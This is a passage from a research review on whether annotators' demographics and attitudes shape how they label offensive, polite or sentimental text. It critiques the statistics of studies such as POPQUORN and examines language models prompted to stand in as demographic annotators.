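Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues against the assumption behind all of this, that post-training gives models their distinctive style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in essays by 13 models. Each feature's amplification ratio is its frequency in the essays divided by its frequency in a large collection of human text, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Mahapatra also compared average ratios before and after tuning for four pairs of models.

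| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

Since none of the p-values is below 0.05, Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not cause the style. But a high p-value can also mean that the data is too noisy to show an effect, and in three of the four pairs the average more than doubled.

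Four pairs are too few to establish that there is no difference. Even if all four had moved in the same direction, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in eight. Treating the four changes as a sample and averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives a typical increase of roughly threefold, with a 95% confidence interval from a halving to a seventeenfold increase. That interval includes both no effect and a very large one.

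The averages are also sensitive to outliers. The tuned OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as its human baseline, and headings alone account for more than four-fifths of its average ratio. Mahapatra doesn't say which test produced the p-values. The Mistral comparison also pairs a tuned version 0.2 model with a base version 0.3 model, so tuning is not the only difference between them.

Mahapatra's data suggests that raters are not the only cause of these habits. The model that overused "delve into" the most was the base version of Llama 3.1, at 178 times the human rate. Mahapatra's explanation is that people usually ask models for formal, explanatory text, while the human collection contains writing of every kind. All 15 prompts in the study asked for essays on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy. Human essays on the same subjects would be a fairer baseline, but some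 of what readers recognise as AI style may come from the kind of text they request.

Other comparisons suggest that post-training itself changes a model's style. In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward gave the base and tuned versions of Llama the same half-finished abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" about 30 times as often, which a difference in the requested kind of text can't easily explain. In 2024, they had tested how well the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. The base model predicted the rewritten abstracts about as well as the human originals, while the tuned model predicted the rewritten ones clearly better.

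These comparisons can't separate the influence of raters from that of writers, because post-training normally uses both example answers and ratings. Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment in which researchers fine-tune identical copies of a base model on the same example answers, then train each copy on ratings from a different English-speaking community. Any consistent difference in the copies' style would come from the raters.

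## Whether different groups label text differently

Raters can pass a community's tastes on to a model only if communities rate differently. Researchers test whether they do by having many people label the same items and report their backgrounds, then comparing the groups' average ratings.

### How to compare groups

A full analysis treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + group effect + rater effect + remainder

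The item effect is how far everyone's ratings of an item tend to be above or below the overall average. Including it adjusts for differences between items, so a group that happened to get nastier comments doesn't look more easily offended. The group effect is the one the study is meant to estimate. The rater effect is how far one person's ratings usually are from their group's average, and the remainder covers everything else, including carelessness.

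Many analyses leave out the rater effect, so they treat fifty ratings from one strict person as independent. *Who and What?* lists three earlier regression studies of harmful language, none of which included a rater effect.

One unusual annotator can also skew the average of a small group. In a group of ten, a person who rates everything two points higher than the others raises the average by 0.2, which is as large as many of the differences that studies report. Annotators' traits are also often correlated. If most of the young annotators are women, an apparent difference between young and old may be a difference between women and men, and regression can separate the two only if the pool has enough young men and older women.

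The groups also need to label the same items. In *GENDIS*, agreement on whether comments about gender were negative, positive or neutral was 0.83 in India and 0.49 in Nigeria, but each country's annotators read only their own country's comments, and the Indian comments may have been clearer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) also used different comments for each group. Three native speakers labelled the Saudi comments for sexism, another three the Egyptian and another three the Moroccan, and the share they called sexist ranged from 34.5% to 49.2%. It is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the annotators rather than the comments.

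*Who and What?* re-analysed a hate speech dataset in which comments full of slang and misspellings had, by coincidence, gone to more Hindu annotators. This made Hindu annotators seem to react differently to slang and misspellings.

### One population, four tasks

The broadest test of annotators' backgrounds is POPQUORN, a dataset introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a site for paid studies, in samples matched to the US population on sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 annotations from them. Some people rated how offensive Reddit comments or how polite emails were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Others answered questions about a passage or rewrote emails to be more polite.

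The table shows some of the differences between groups after accounting for the item. The question-answering score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words a person highlighted match the official answer. An asterisk marks differences that were significant at the 5% level in the original analysis.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02 | −0.04* | −0.03* |
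| Black and Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* | −0.09* |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41* | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| White and Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* | −0.06* |
| Aged 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31* | +0.25* | 0.00 |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 | −0.14* | +0.06* |

The three full analyses contain 48 such comparisons, so two or three would be significant by chance alone. Far more were significant, but the analyses did not include a rater effect.

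### Offensive comments

For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 50 comments each. Black participants' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White participants'. Pei and Jurgens warn that a model trained on White people's labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to others.

When *Who and What?* repeated the analysis with a rater effect, none of the differences remained significant, though the estimates hardly changed. The gap between Black and Asian participants was still 0.19, but its standard error rose 3.6-fold, from 0.045 to 0.160, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to +0.50. That increase corresponds to a design effect of about 13, so for this purpose the 13,036 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A sample of 262 people that matches the US population has only about 35 Black members, too few to tell whether the gap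 is zero or half a point.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the scores that the same comments had received in an earlier dataset, Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They infer that mostly White people had labelled Ruddit. But the number of raters could explain the whole gap, because White participants supplied most of the ratings for each comment, and an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Suppose a comment had six White raters and one Black rater, and race made no difference. Individuals agreed only weakly with each other on this task (0.29), so a correlation of 0.66 for the average of six raters would shrink to about 0.42 for one.

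Annotators' beliefs predict how they label text better than their race does, at least for posts about race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five merely contained swearing.

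Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did those who placed more value on the freedom to say offensive things (−0.47) and those with more conservative politics (−0.44). Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, and differed only slightly in how offensive they found them (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

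The strongest of these correlations is slightly circular. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, several of the posts express those attitudes, for example by asking why there is no white history month, and people rarely call their own views racist. The correlation still matters to dataset builders, because a pool balanced by race but not by politics could miss the larger disagreement.

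In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six raters per post, and the analysis accounted for differences between individual raters. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings, but the link between ratings and views on free speech was only borderline.

Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to rate African American English as more toxic than Black annotators did. They found no such difference, but ratings did vary somewhat with annotators' beliefs. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated the dialect posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the second, conservatives rated such posts as more offensive and more racist, the latter especially when a post contained a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Conservatives may have been reacting partly to vulgarity rather than dialect,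 since the second study's posts could include swearing, which conservatives in the first study also found more offensive.

### Offensiveness across countries

All of these participants lived in the United States. The largest cross-country collection, *D3CODE*, has 4,309 annotators from 21 countries. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which describes the same recruitment, reports at least 100 people per country except in South Korea and Qatar. Each person rated 40 comments. *D3CODE* (2024) shows that the regional samples also differed in gender and age. Women made up 41% of the participants from sub-Saharan Africa and 59% of those from North America, and 60% of the African participants were 30 or younger, compared with 31% in Oceania.

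*Who and What?*, a 2026 re-analysis, split these annotators randomly into two equal groups and looked for effects that appeared in both. The only trait that had a consistent effect by itself was care, which is how much people value protecting others from harm. No country had a consistent effect by itself, but country mattered in combination with other factors. For example, age and social status affected ratings differently in Egypt than elsewhere. About half of all the effects appeared in both groups, but a distinctive Egyptian reaction to abusive words appeared in only one.

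This doesn't show that countries agree. The method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero. It also includes participants' moral values, so if one country's participants score higher on care, the analysis may attribute a difference to care even though it is also a difference between countries. The comments were all in English, so participants in Egypt or China may resemble American annotators more than most of their compatriots do.

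However, one effect did not reappear in the other half, even though the two halves had similar backgrounds, read the same comments, followed the same instructions and had around 2,000 people each. A study with three people per country therefore has little chance of finding a stable national difference.

### Politeness and social meaning

In POPQUORN's politeness task, 506 people rated 3,718 emails. Every older age group found the emails more polite than people aged 18 to 25 did, and people with degrees found them less polite than people who had only finished high school. Pei and Jurgens suggest that people with higher status may read the same message differently.

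This analysis did not include a rater effect either. If adding one widened the margins of error as much as it did for offensiveness, the college-degree gap and several age gaps would still be significant, but the race and sex gaps would not. This is only a rough guide, because raters agreed more about politeness (0.43) than about offensiveness.

In the rewriting task, 257 people made emails more polite. Their versions were 26% longer on average, and other participants rated them 3.6 for politeness, compared with 2.8 for the originals. People used more thanks, positive words and greetings, rather than just adding "please". Pei and Jurgens state that background is significantly associated with people's work on all four tasks, but they report no comparison of groups for this one. A comparison would have been useful because this is the only task in which annotators write, which makes it the closest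 to translation. Each email was rewritten only 1.6 times on average, so few emails have versions by people from different groups.

In *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people in Britain and the United States read comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube and ticked any of ten social meanings they saw, such as support, conflict, trust or fun. The annotators' sex, age and education had modest effects on the labels, while the platform a comment came from had the strongest effect. The platform effect mainly reflects differences in the text rather than in the annotators, since Instagram comments contain more praise and encouragement.

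Men ticked an average of 1.83 meanings per comment and women 1.70. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated about 28,000 responses as if each came from a different person, so it overstates the certainty.

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that people from the same group agree with each other more than the whole pool does. Their figures for sex support this only for women, since men agreed with each other more than the whole pool did in 8 of 36 comparisons. The figures are also hard to rely on, because the paper's two measures of agreement on YouTube comments about romance are 0.94 and 0.13.

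### Sentiment

Sentiment labels record whether a text or speaker is positive or negative. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) collected about 15 ratings for each of 500 video clips from an existing dataset, MOSEI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Older annotators gave slightly more positive ratings. The increase was 0.0045 points per year of age, so a 40-year age gap would shift a rating by about 0.18 points. The difference by gender was 0.07 points. Both differences were statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for variation between individual raters.

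The team then asked how much such differences could alter a model's measured accuracy. They sorted the annotators into 16 groups by age and sex, and calculated each clip's label as a weighted average of the groups' ratings. They chose one set of weights to make the new labels as close as possible to MOSEI's originals, and another to make them as different as possible. They tested three models from the time, trained on the original labels. The table shows how often two of them correctly judged a clip as positive or negative.

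| Labels used for scoring | MulT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEI's original labels | 79.1% | 86.1% |
| New labels, weighted to be most similar | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| New labels, weighted to match the US population | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| New labels, weighted to be least similar | 72.9% | 72.9% |

For MulT, the choice of group weights changed accuracy by 4.9 points. Ding and colleagues point out that this is more than the improvement many papers claim. But the lowest accuracy comes from a mix of people chosen to produce a bad result. Weighting the groups to match the US population lowered accuracy by only about one point.

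Even the 4.9 points may not all be due to age and sex. With 15 ratings per clip and 16 groups, each group had about one rating per clip. If the extreme weights rely on a few groups, they average two or three ratings per clip instead of 15, which is noisier regardless of the raters' age and sex. A fair comparison would apply the same weights to groups drawn at random.

Replacing the annotators mattered more than reweighting them. MAG-XLNet's score fell 9.5 points when new people labelled the clips, even with weights chosen to match the original labels as closely as possible. It also fell behind MulT, which it had beaten by 7 points on the original labels. The new annotators had not seen MOSEI's training videos for annotators, so differences in instruction may partly explain these changes.

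*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports only one significant result, from another sentiment dataset, in which about 1,480 people rated texts on five levels from very negative to very positive. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes.

Biester and colleagues used a permutation test, which avoids the problem of the missing rater effect. They shuffled the annotators' genders up to 10,000 times, keeping each person's ratings together, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. For sentiment, this gave p = 0.02 after a correction for multiple tests. But they chose what to compare after looking at the charts. That makes a significant result easier to get, so the one positive finding is weaker than it looks.

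### Word meanings, inference and reading

The other three datasets showed no significant difference between men and women. In one, 353 people rated how similar and how related pairs of words were. Some pairs were chosen because men and women make different word associations, but the difference between their ratings was just short of significant for similarity (p = 0.053) and far from significant for relatedness (p = 0.79). In another, 493 people judged whether the author of a text believed a statement (p = 0.76).

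The last dataset, of emotions in news headlines, was labelled by only three men and three women, so it could hardly have shown a statistically significant difference between them. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the split by gender showed the largest difference, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Biester and colleagues recognise that one or two unusual annotators may have produced the visible differences.

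These results are consistent with POPQUORN. Biester and colleagues tested only gender, which also had little effect in POPQUORN. The larger differences in POPQUORN were by race, age and education.

POPQUORN found differences between groups even in question answering. Its 459 participants each answered ten questions about encyclopedia passages by highlighting the answer or recognising that the passage contained none. People in their early fifties scored 0.12 higher than the youngest group, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high school education. Black and Hispanic participants scored lower than White and Asian participants, which Pei and Jurgens connect to unequal schooling in the United States. Their analysis accounts for the level of a person's education but not its quality, so it can't separate the effect of race from that of the schools people went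 to.

The score also depends on more than understanding. When the team checked a sample of imperfect answers, people had mostly found the right answer but highlighted too many words. A group that usually highlights whole phrases would lose points for it. In 8 of the 50 questions the team checked, the participants were right and the official answer was wrong.

### Subjective and factual tasks

Whether a task is "subjective" or "factual" is therefore a poor guide to whether groups will differ on it. Groups differed on reading questions even though these have right answers, while men and women in POPQUORN gave similar ratings for offensiveness, which has no right answer.

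A better guide may be whether the text concerns something the groups already disagree about. The largest differences in these studies appeared when people with different beliefs about race rated posts about race. In the cross-country data, *Who and What?* found signs that women gave higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution, although women and men did not differ in general. Biester and colleagues note that earlier studies which found differences mostly concerned racism, hate speech or politics. But the word pairs in their own study were meant to bring out gender differences and did not clearly do so, which is some evidence against this explanation.

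If the explanation is right, an average over a whole dataset will hide differences that are large for only a few items. In POPQUORN, age had no overall effect on offensiveness ratings once the analysis included an effect for each rater, but hateful words still raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Dataset builders could look for such items first and recruit a wider range of annotators for them.

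How to respond to a difference between groups depends on whether the task is factual or subjective. If one group more often misses the answer in a passage, its labels contain more errors, and better instructions or a second check can help. Those steps would not make labels more correct when one group finds a joke more insulting than another does.

### How often datasets report annotators' backgrounds

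Most datasets don't permit any of these comparisons, even in hate speech research, which has paid unusual attention to who labels its data. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 78 (58%) gave no information about the annotators' demographics.

| Information about annotators | Datasets reporting it, out of 135 |
|---|---|
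| Age | 33 |
| Gender | 33 |
| Language | 32 |
| Education | 18 |
| Nationality or location | 18 |
| Profession, income or similar | 10 |
| Experience with the subject, social media or online abuse | 7 |
| Sexual orientation | 6 |
| Political leaning | 3 |

Gender is among the traits that builders report most often, though it made little difference in most of the studies above. Political leaning is one of the better predictors of how people label posts about race, but builders report it less often than any other trait in the table. They may have good reasons for not asking about it, since political views are sensitive.

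Many dataset builders never had the information. Biester and colleagues asked the researchers behind 23 dataset papers for it, and 16 replied. Most of those 16 said they had not collected it or thought of doing so.

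## How much of annotators' disagreement demographics explain

Two groups' average ratings can differ even when a person's group is a poor guide to that person's ratings. Researchers broadly agree that averages sometimes differ by race, age or education, as they did in parts of the POPQUORN dataset. They disagree about how much demographics help predict an individual's ratings. Some argue that demographics add almost nothing once a researcher has seen how a person labels. Others reply that the tests have been too coarse, because they compared all women with all men instead of, say, older conservative women with younger liberal ones.

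### Splitting the variance

One kind of test uses a multilevel model to estimate how much of the variance in ratings is due to each of the item, group and rater effects described earlier. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the general method.

How much demographics explain depends on whether the researcher measures it as a share of the total variance in ratings or of the disagreement, which is only the variance among people who rate the same item. Total variance also includes differences between items that hardly anyone disputes, such as the difference between a death threat and a birthday greeting. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgments about harmful prompts, ten of 13 demographic and psychological traits were significant predictors, but together they explained only 2.3% of the total variance. Most of the variance was between prompts, which limits how much any trait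 can explain. If three quarters of the variance was between prompts, for example, the traits would explain about 9% of the disagreement.

On some tasks, demographics can explain very little of the variation in scores. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in its scores to differences between questions and 1.1% to differences between annotators. A trait that made annotators consistently strict or lenient could explain at most that 1.1%.

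Opinion surveys are a useful comparison because everyone answers the same question. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used age, gender, education, income and left-right politics to predict people's answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. The median correlation between predicted and actual answers within a country was 0.21, so the five traits explained about 4% of the variance. The highest was 0.47, or 22% of the variance, for how people felt about their household income, which is closely tied to one of the predictors. Demographics are therefore a weak guide to individuals' answers in surveys too, but pollsters still sample people from a range of demographic groups.

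### A large odds ratio in sexism labels

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. After exclusions, about 650 annotators remained. The odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times the odds for a White annotator, so if a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar Black annotator would have an 85% chance.

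Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographics explain only about 8% of the variance, and attribute the other 92% to the tweets. Their own estimates don't support either figure.

| Source of variance | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Remainder | 3.29 | 8% |

The 92% is the sum of the first three rows, and tweets alone account for about 79%. The remaining 8% is the residual variance, which this type of model fixes at π²/3. None of the four rows includes the effects of demographic traits, and the paper doesn't report their share.

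The label still depends far more on the tweet than on the annotator. The tweets vary so much that most are not borderline, so a large odds ratio can have a small overall effect. For example, if a White annotator had a 1% chance of calling a tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 would raise that chance to only 5%. A model that used only demographics matched people's labels 49% of the time, while one that also accounted for differences between tweets and between annotators matched them 74% of the time.

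The odds ratio of 5.5 for Black annotators is weak evidence. It is not marked as significant at the 5% level in the results table, and some of the Black annotators lived in Africa, which has an odds ratio of 0.06 compared with Europe in the same model. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.3 for a Black annotator in Africa, so the model predicts that this person is less likely than a White annotator in Europe to call a tweet sexist, although the 5.5 alone suggests the opposite.

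### Predicting familiar people and strangers

The other kind of test trains a model to predict each person's labels and checks whether demographic information makes the predictions more accurate. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues did this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using part of a large toxicity dataset that Deepak Kumar and others published in 2021. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

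The sample had 111,780 labels by 5,002 Americans. The baseline model processed the text in a shared component and had a separate output layer for each annotator. The team then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, using one trait at a time. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

Grouping annotators by their actual demographics worked no better than grouping them at random. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for women's labels was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for any trait.

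This result is narrow because the baseline had already trained on about 17 labels from each person. If women tended to be stricter, each woman's own layer could learn that from her labels. The experiment suggests that demographics add little to someone's past labels, but it doesn't show that they would be useless for predicting the labels of someone the model hasn't seen. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledged that groups based on a single trait might be "too coarse".

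Orlikowski's 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, dealt with both problems. Pei and Jurgens, who had created POPQUORN, were among the co-authors. The team combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text with the person's age, gender, race and education, with an ID number for the person, or with both.

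They also split the data in two ways. When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in the training data, the four traits improved the predictions a little and the ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID numbers alone. When the annotators were also new, the traits barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

Demographics can help a model predict familiar annotators but not new ones because a detailed profile can identify a person. Suppose only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. A model can learn her habits from that description without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. To check this, the team compared people whose combination of traits was unique with people who shared a common one. The large gains were among the people with unique profiles, and there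 were no consistent gains for the others.

This is the best evidence that demographics predict little about a new person, but many groups had few members in the datasets. The offensiveness ratings, for example, came from POPQUORN, which had too few Black raters to estimate the racial gap reliably and perhaps too few for a model to learn it. The profiles also left out politics.

### The case for finer combinations

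Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that earlier models had no good way to learn patterns shared by a group. Their model contains several specialised subnetworks and uses each annotator's demographics to help choose among them. On the Kumar toxicity data, it had lower error in every demographic group than the other models they compared. It did worse than a Llama model on chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence. Jurgens also co-authored this paper, so the two sides overlap.

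However, the model also learned a separate representation of each annotator, and Xu and colleagues report that the overlap between training and test annotators was 85% to 92% in four of the five datasets. The overlap was only 40% in the toxicity data, which makes that result more interesting, but the models being compared differed in design as well as in the information they used.

Zhang and Çöltekin replied directly to the 2023 study in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026). Using the same toxicity data and a hate speech dataset, they concluded that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially. Their profiles had at least six traits, including political ideology. During training, their method moved the profiles of people who agreed about a text closer together and those of people who disagreed further apart.

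The table gives their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and traits, simplest version | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and traits, new method | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 model didn't benefit from demographics because it had to train a separate output for each person on about 20 labels. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which used one shared model for everyone.

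The paper split its training and test data by text, not by annotator, so it can't show that its findings about demographics carry over to new people. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data, 2,315 appear in the training set, so at most one test annotator was new. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test annotators were new, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

Detailed profiles also make it easier to identify individuals. In the hate speech data, the categories for education, age, gender, race and sexuality allow at least 576 combinations, and political ideology multiplies that number. With only 2,316 people, many must have shared their profile with few others or nobody. The gains could therefore come from the same source as those in *Beyond Demographics*.

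The comparison with the text-only model is also unfair, because that model was the only one trained on majority labels. Its low score is partly due to its text encoder, the component that turns text into numbers. With two other encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech and the new method about 0.71. The gap on toxicity was 0.03 to 0.04. Even the best toxicity score is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every comment toxic would score 0.618, higher than every model in the table except the last.

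The 2025 study has the better test of predicting new annotators' labels, and it found almost no benefit. The reply shows that rich profiles can help a model predict the labels of annotators in its training data, which the 2025 study had also found. None of these studies tested profiles that included politics on new annotators. The Kumar data would suit such a test because it covers more than 17,000 annotators and includes their politics and religion. A fair test would train the text-only model on individual labels and include a version with shuffled profiles.

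### Disagreement that fits no group

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) examines whether some disagreement can't be attributed to any group, recorded or not. The study measured how far each comment's ratings split into camps, from 0 for a single cluster to 1 for two equally high peaks. It then looked, for each comment, for any group of at least three annotators whose ratings were not split.

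In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such group. In two datasets of chatbot conversations, with about 70 to 123 raters each, every item had one.

The number of raters largely explains this contrast. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale. Every group of three has a gap between its ratings and so counts as split. Among 11 or more raters, at least three must have chosen the same rating, and those three form a group without a split. The result therefore shows that five ratings reveal little about the causes of disagreement, but it doesn't show that the disagreement has no social cause.

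Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also compared how divided each demographic group was internally with how divided random groups of the same size were. Race had significant effects in three of the four datasets and gender in two. Most effects were small, less than 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their direction is hard to interpret. By the formula, a positive score means that a group is more divided internally than a random one, but they state the opposite in the text. The score for Black raters was also slightly negative in one chatbot dataset and slightly positive in the other.

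Men and women can have the same average toxicity rating over a whole dataset even if they disagree about individual comments. For example, men might find one comment toxic and women a different one.

### Wording and attitudes

The Bayesian analysis in *Who and What?* tested for effects of up to 19 annotator characteristics, more than 300 text features, and the interactions between them in four English datasets of harmful language. In POPQUORN and a hate speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did.

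In the hate speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and might show no effect of age. In POPQUORN, men and women responded differently to comments that named people.

These findings support the argument that single traits are too coarse, but they don't give dataset builders a reliable list of trait combinations. Only negative words had a clear effect in both datasets, and they aren't an annotator trait. The analysis also tested hundreds of possible effects in each dataset, and its strong bias towards zero may have hidden real but modest ones.

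Attitudes are the main alternative to demographics as an explanation for disagreement. Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs about race predicted their ratings of racist posts better than their own race did. *Who and What?* later reported something similar for three subsets of the Kumar data. Only two annotator characteristics had a clear effect in all three: whether the person minded seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. But wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic, so these answers restate the label more than they explain it. More general attitudes mattered only in combination with other traits.

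Attitudes don't always predict annotators' judgments better than demographics do. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They trained a classifier to predict a commenter's verdict from the post and up to five of the commenter's earlier comments.

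| Earlier comments used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| About relationships | 56.0 |
| About experiences | 56.1 |
| Expressing attitudes | 57.4 |
| Giving demographic details | 58.6 |
| The five most similar to the post, of any type | 62.6 |

Demographics were slightly more useful than attitudes, but the categories were loose. Henderson and colleagues sorted comments by searching for set phrases, so "I think" could count as an attitude whatever followed it, and "I'm happily married" counted as demographic. The person's own comments about similar situations were the most useful. This fits the 2025 study's finding that examples of a person's judgments predict that person's labels better than a profile does.

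### How 4% can reverse a majority

Demographics can matter for a dataset even when they explain only a small share of the variance. Suppose each person privately scores how offensive a comment is and says "yes" if the score is above some cutoff. The population has two equal groups. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages differ by 0.4.

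Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance within groups is 1, so group membership explains 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%, of the variance between people. This is close to the 4% in the European survey.

The table shows how the groups would answer for comments that divide the whole population to different degrees.

| Whole population saying yes | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
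|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 42% |
| 55% | 63% | 47% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% |
| 90% | 93% | 87% |

Large pools drawn from the two groups would reach opposite majority labels only if between 42% and 58% of the population considers the comment offensive. If the population is evenly divided, a pool from the higher-scoring group would label the comment offensive, and a pool from the other group would label it inoffensive. If 55% of the population considers it offensive, a pool from the lower-scoring group would reverse the majority.

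The same example shows why demographics help so little in prediction tests. Knowing someone's group improves a yes-or-no guess only for comments in that narrow range, because elsewhere the best guess is the same for both groups. If comments vary about twice as much as people's reactions to them, as the tweets did in the sexism study, only about 8% fall in that range. Knowing the group would then make about 0.3% more of the guesses correct. In the 2023 experiment, the scores for men and women typically varied by 0.5 points or more between runs, so it could not have detected an effect this small.

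How much the group matters also depends on the size of the pool. By the error formula given earlier, recruiting from only one group adds a squared bias of 0.04 to the error in estimating a comment's average score. The error from having only n people is 1/n, which is 0.2 for five people, 0.04 for 25 and 0.01 for 100. Which group the annotators come from therefore matters less than which individuals take part when there are fewer than 25 annotators, and more when there are over 25.

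In real data, the gap between the two groups probably varies from comment to comment. Suppose they differ by a full standard deviation on one comment in ten and not at all on the rest. Group membership would then explain only 2.4% of the disagreement over the whole dataset, less than before. But if half the population would call a comment in that tenth offensive, the share would be 69% in one group and 31% in the other.

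## Whether language models can stand in for missing annotators

If a pool has no Black raters or nobody over 60, its builder could tell a language model to answer as such a person would, and use the model's labels in place of the missing ones. Researchers call this demographic prompting. Its main attraction is its low cost. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary labels on German TikTok comments cost about eight cents each from crowd workers and about a tenth of a cent each from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

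Orlikowski's 2025 study found that a profile barely improves predictions about an unfamiliar annotator, so a simulated annotator is unlikely to match any particular person. Simulating annotators could still be useful if the model's answers resembled those of the group as a whole.

### Scoring a simulated rater

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether 23 language models could stand in for missing annotators. One of their prompts opens with the profile "you are White" and "You are 35 to 39 years old". It then tells the model to imagine reading a comment on Reddit and asks "how offensive do you think it is?", followed by the comment and five options from (A) "not offensive at all" to (E) "very offensive". The prompt ends just before the answer letter, so the researchers can record the probability the model assigns to each letter. A second prompt leaves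 out the profile.

They compared these probabilities with ratings from real members of the group. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment attacking laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The model was Meta's Llama 70B.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | |
| Model with male profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 |
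| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Model with female profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Model with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | |

The score uses cumulative shares: the share at A, the share at A or B, and so on. If P is the model's cumulative share and Q is the group's,

score = 1 − ¼ × Σ |P − Q|

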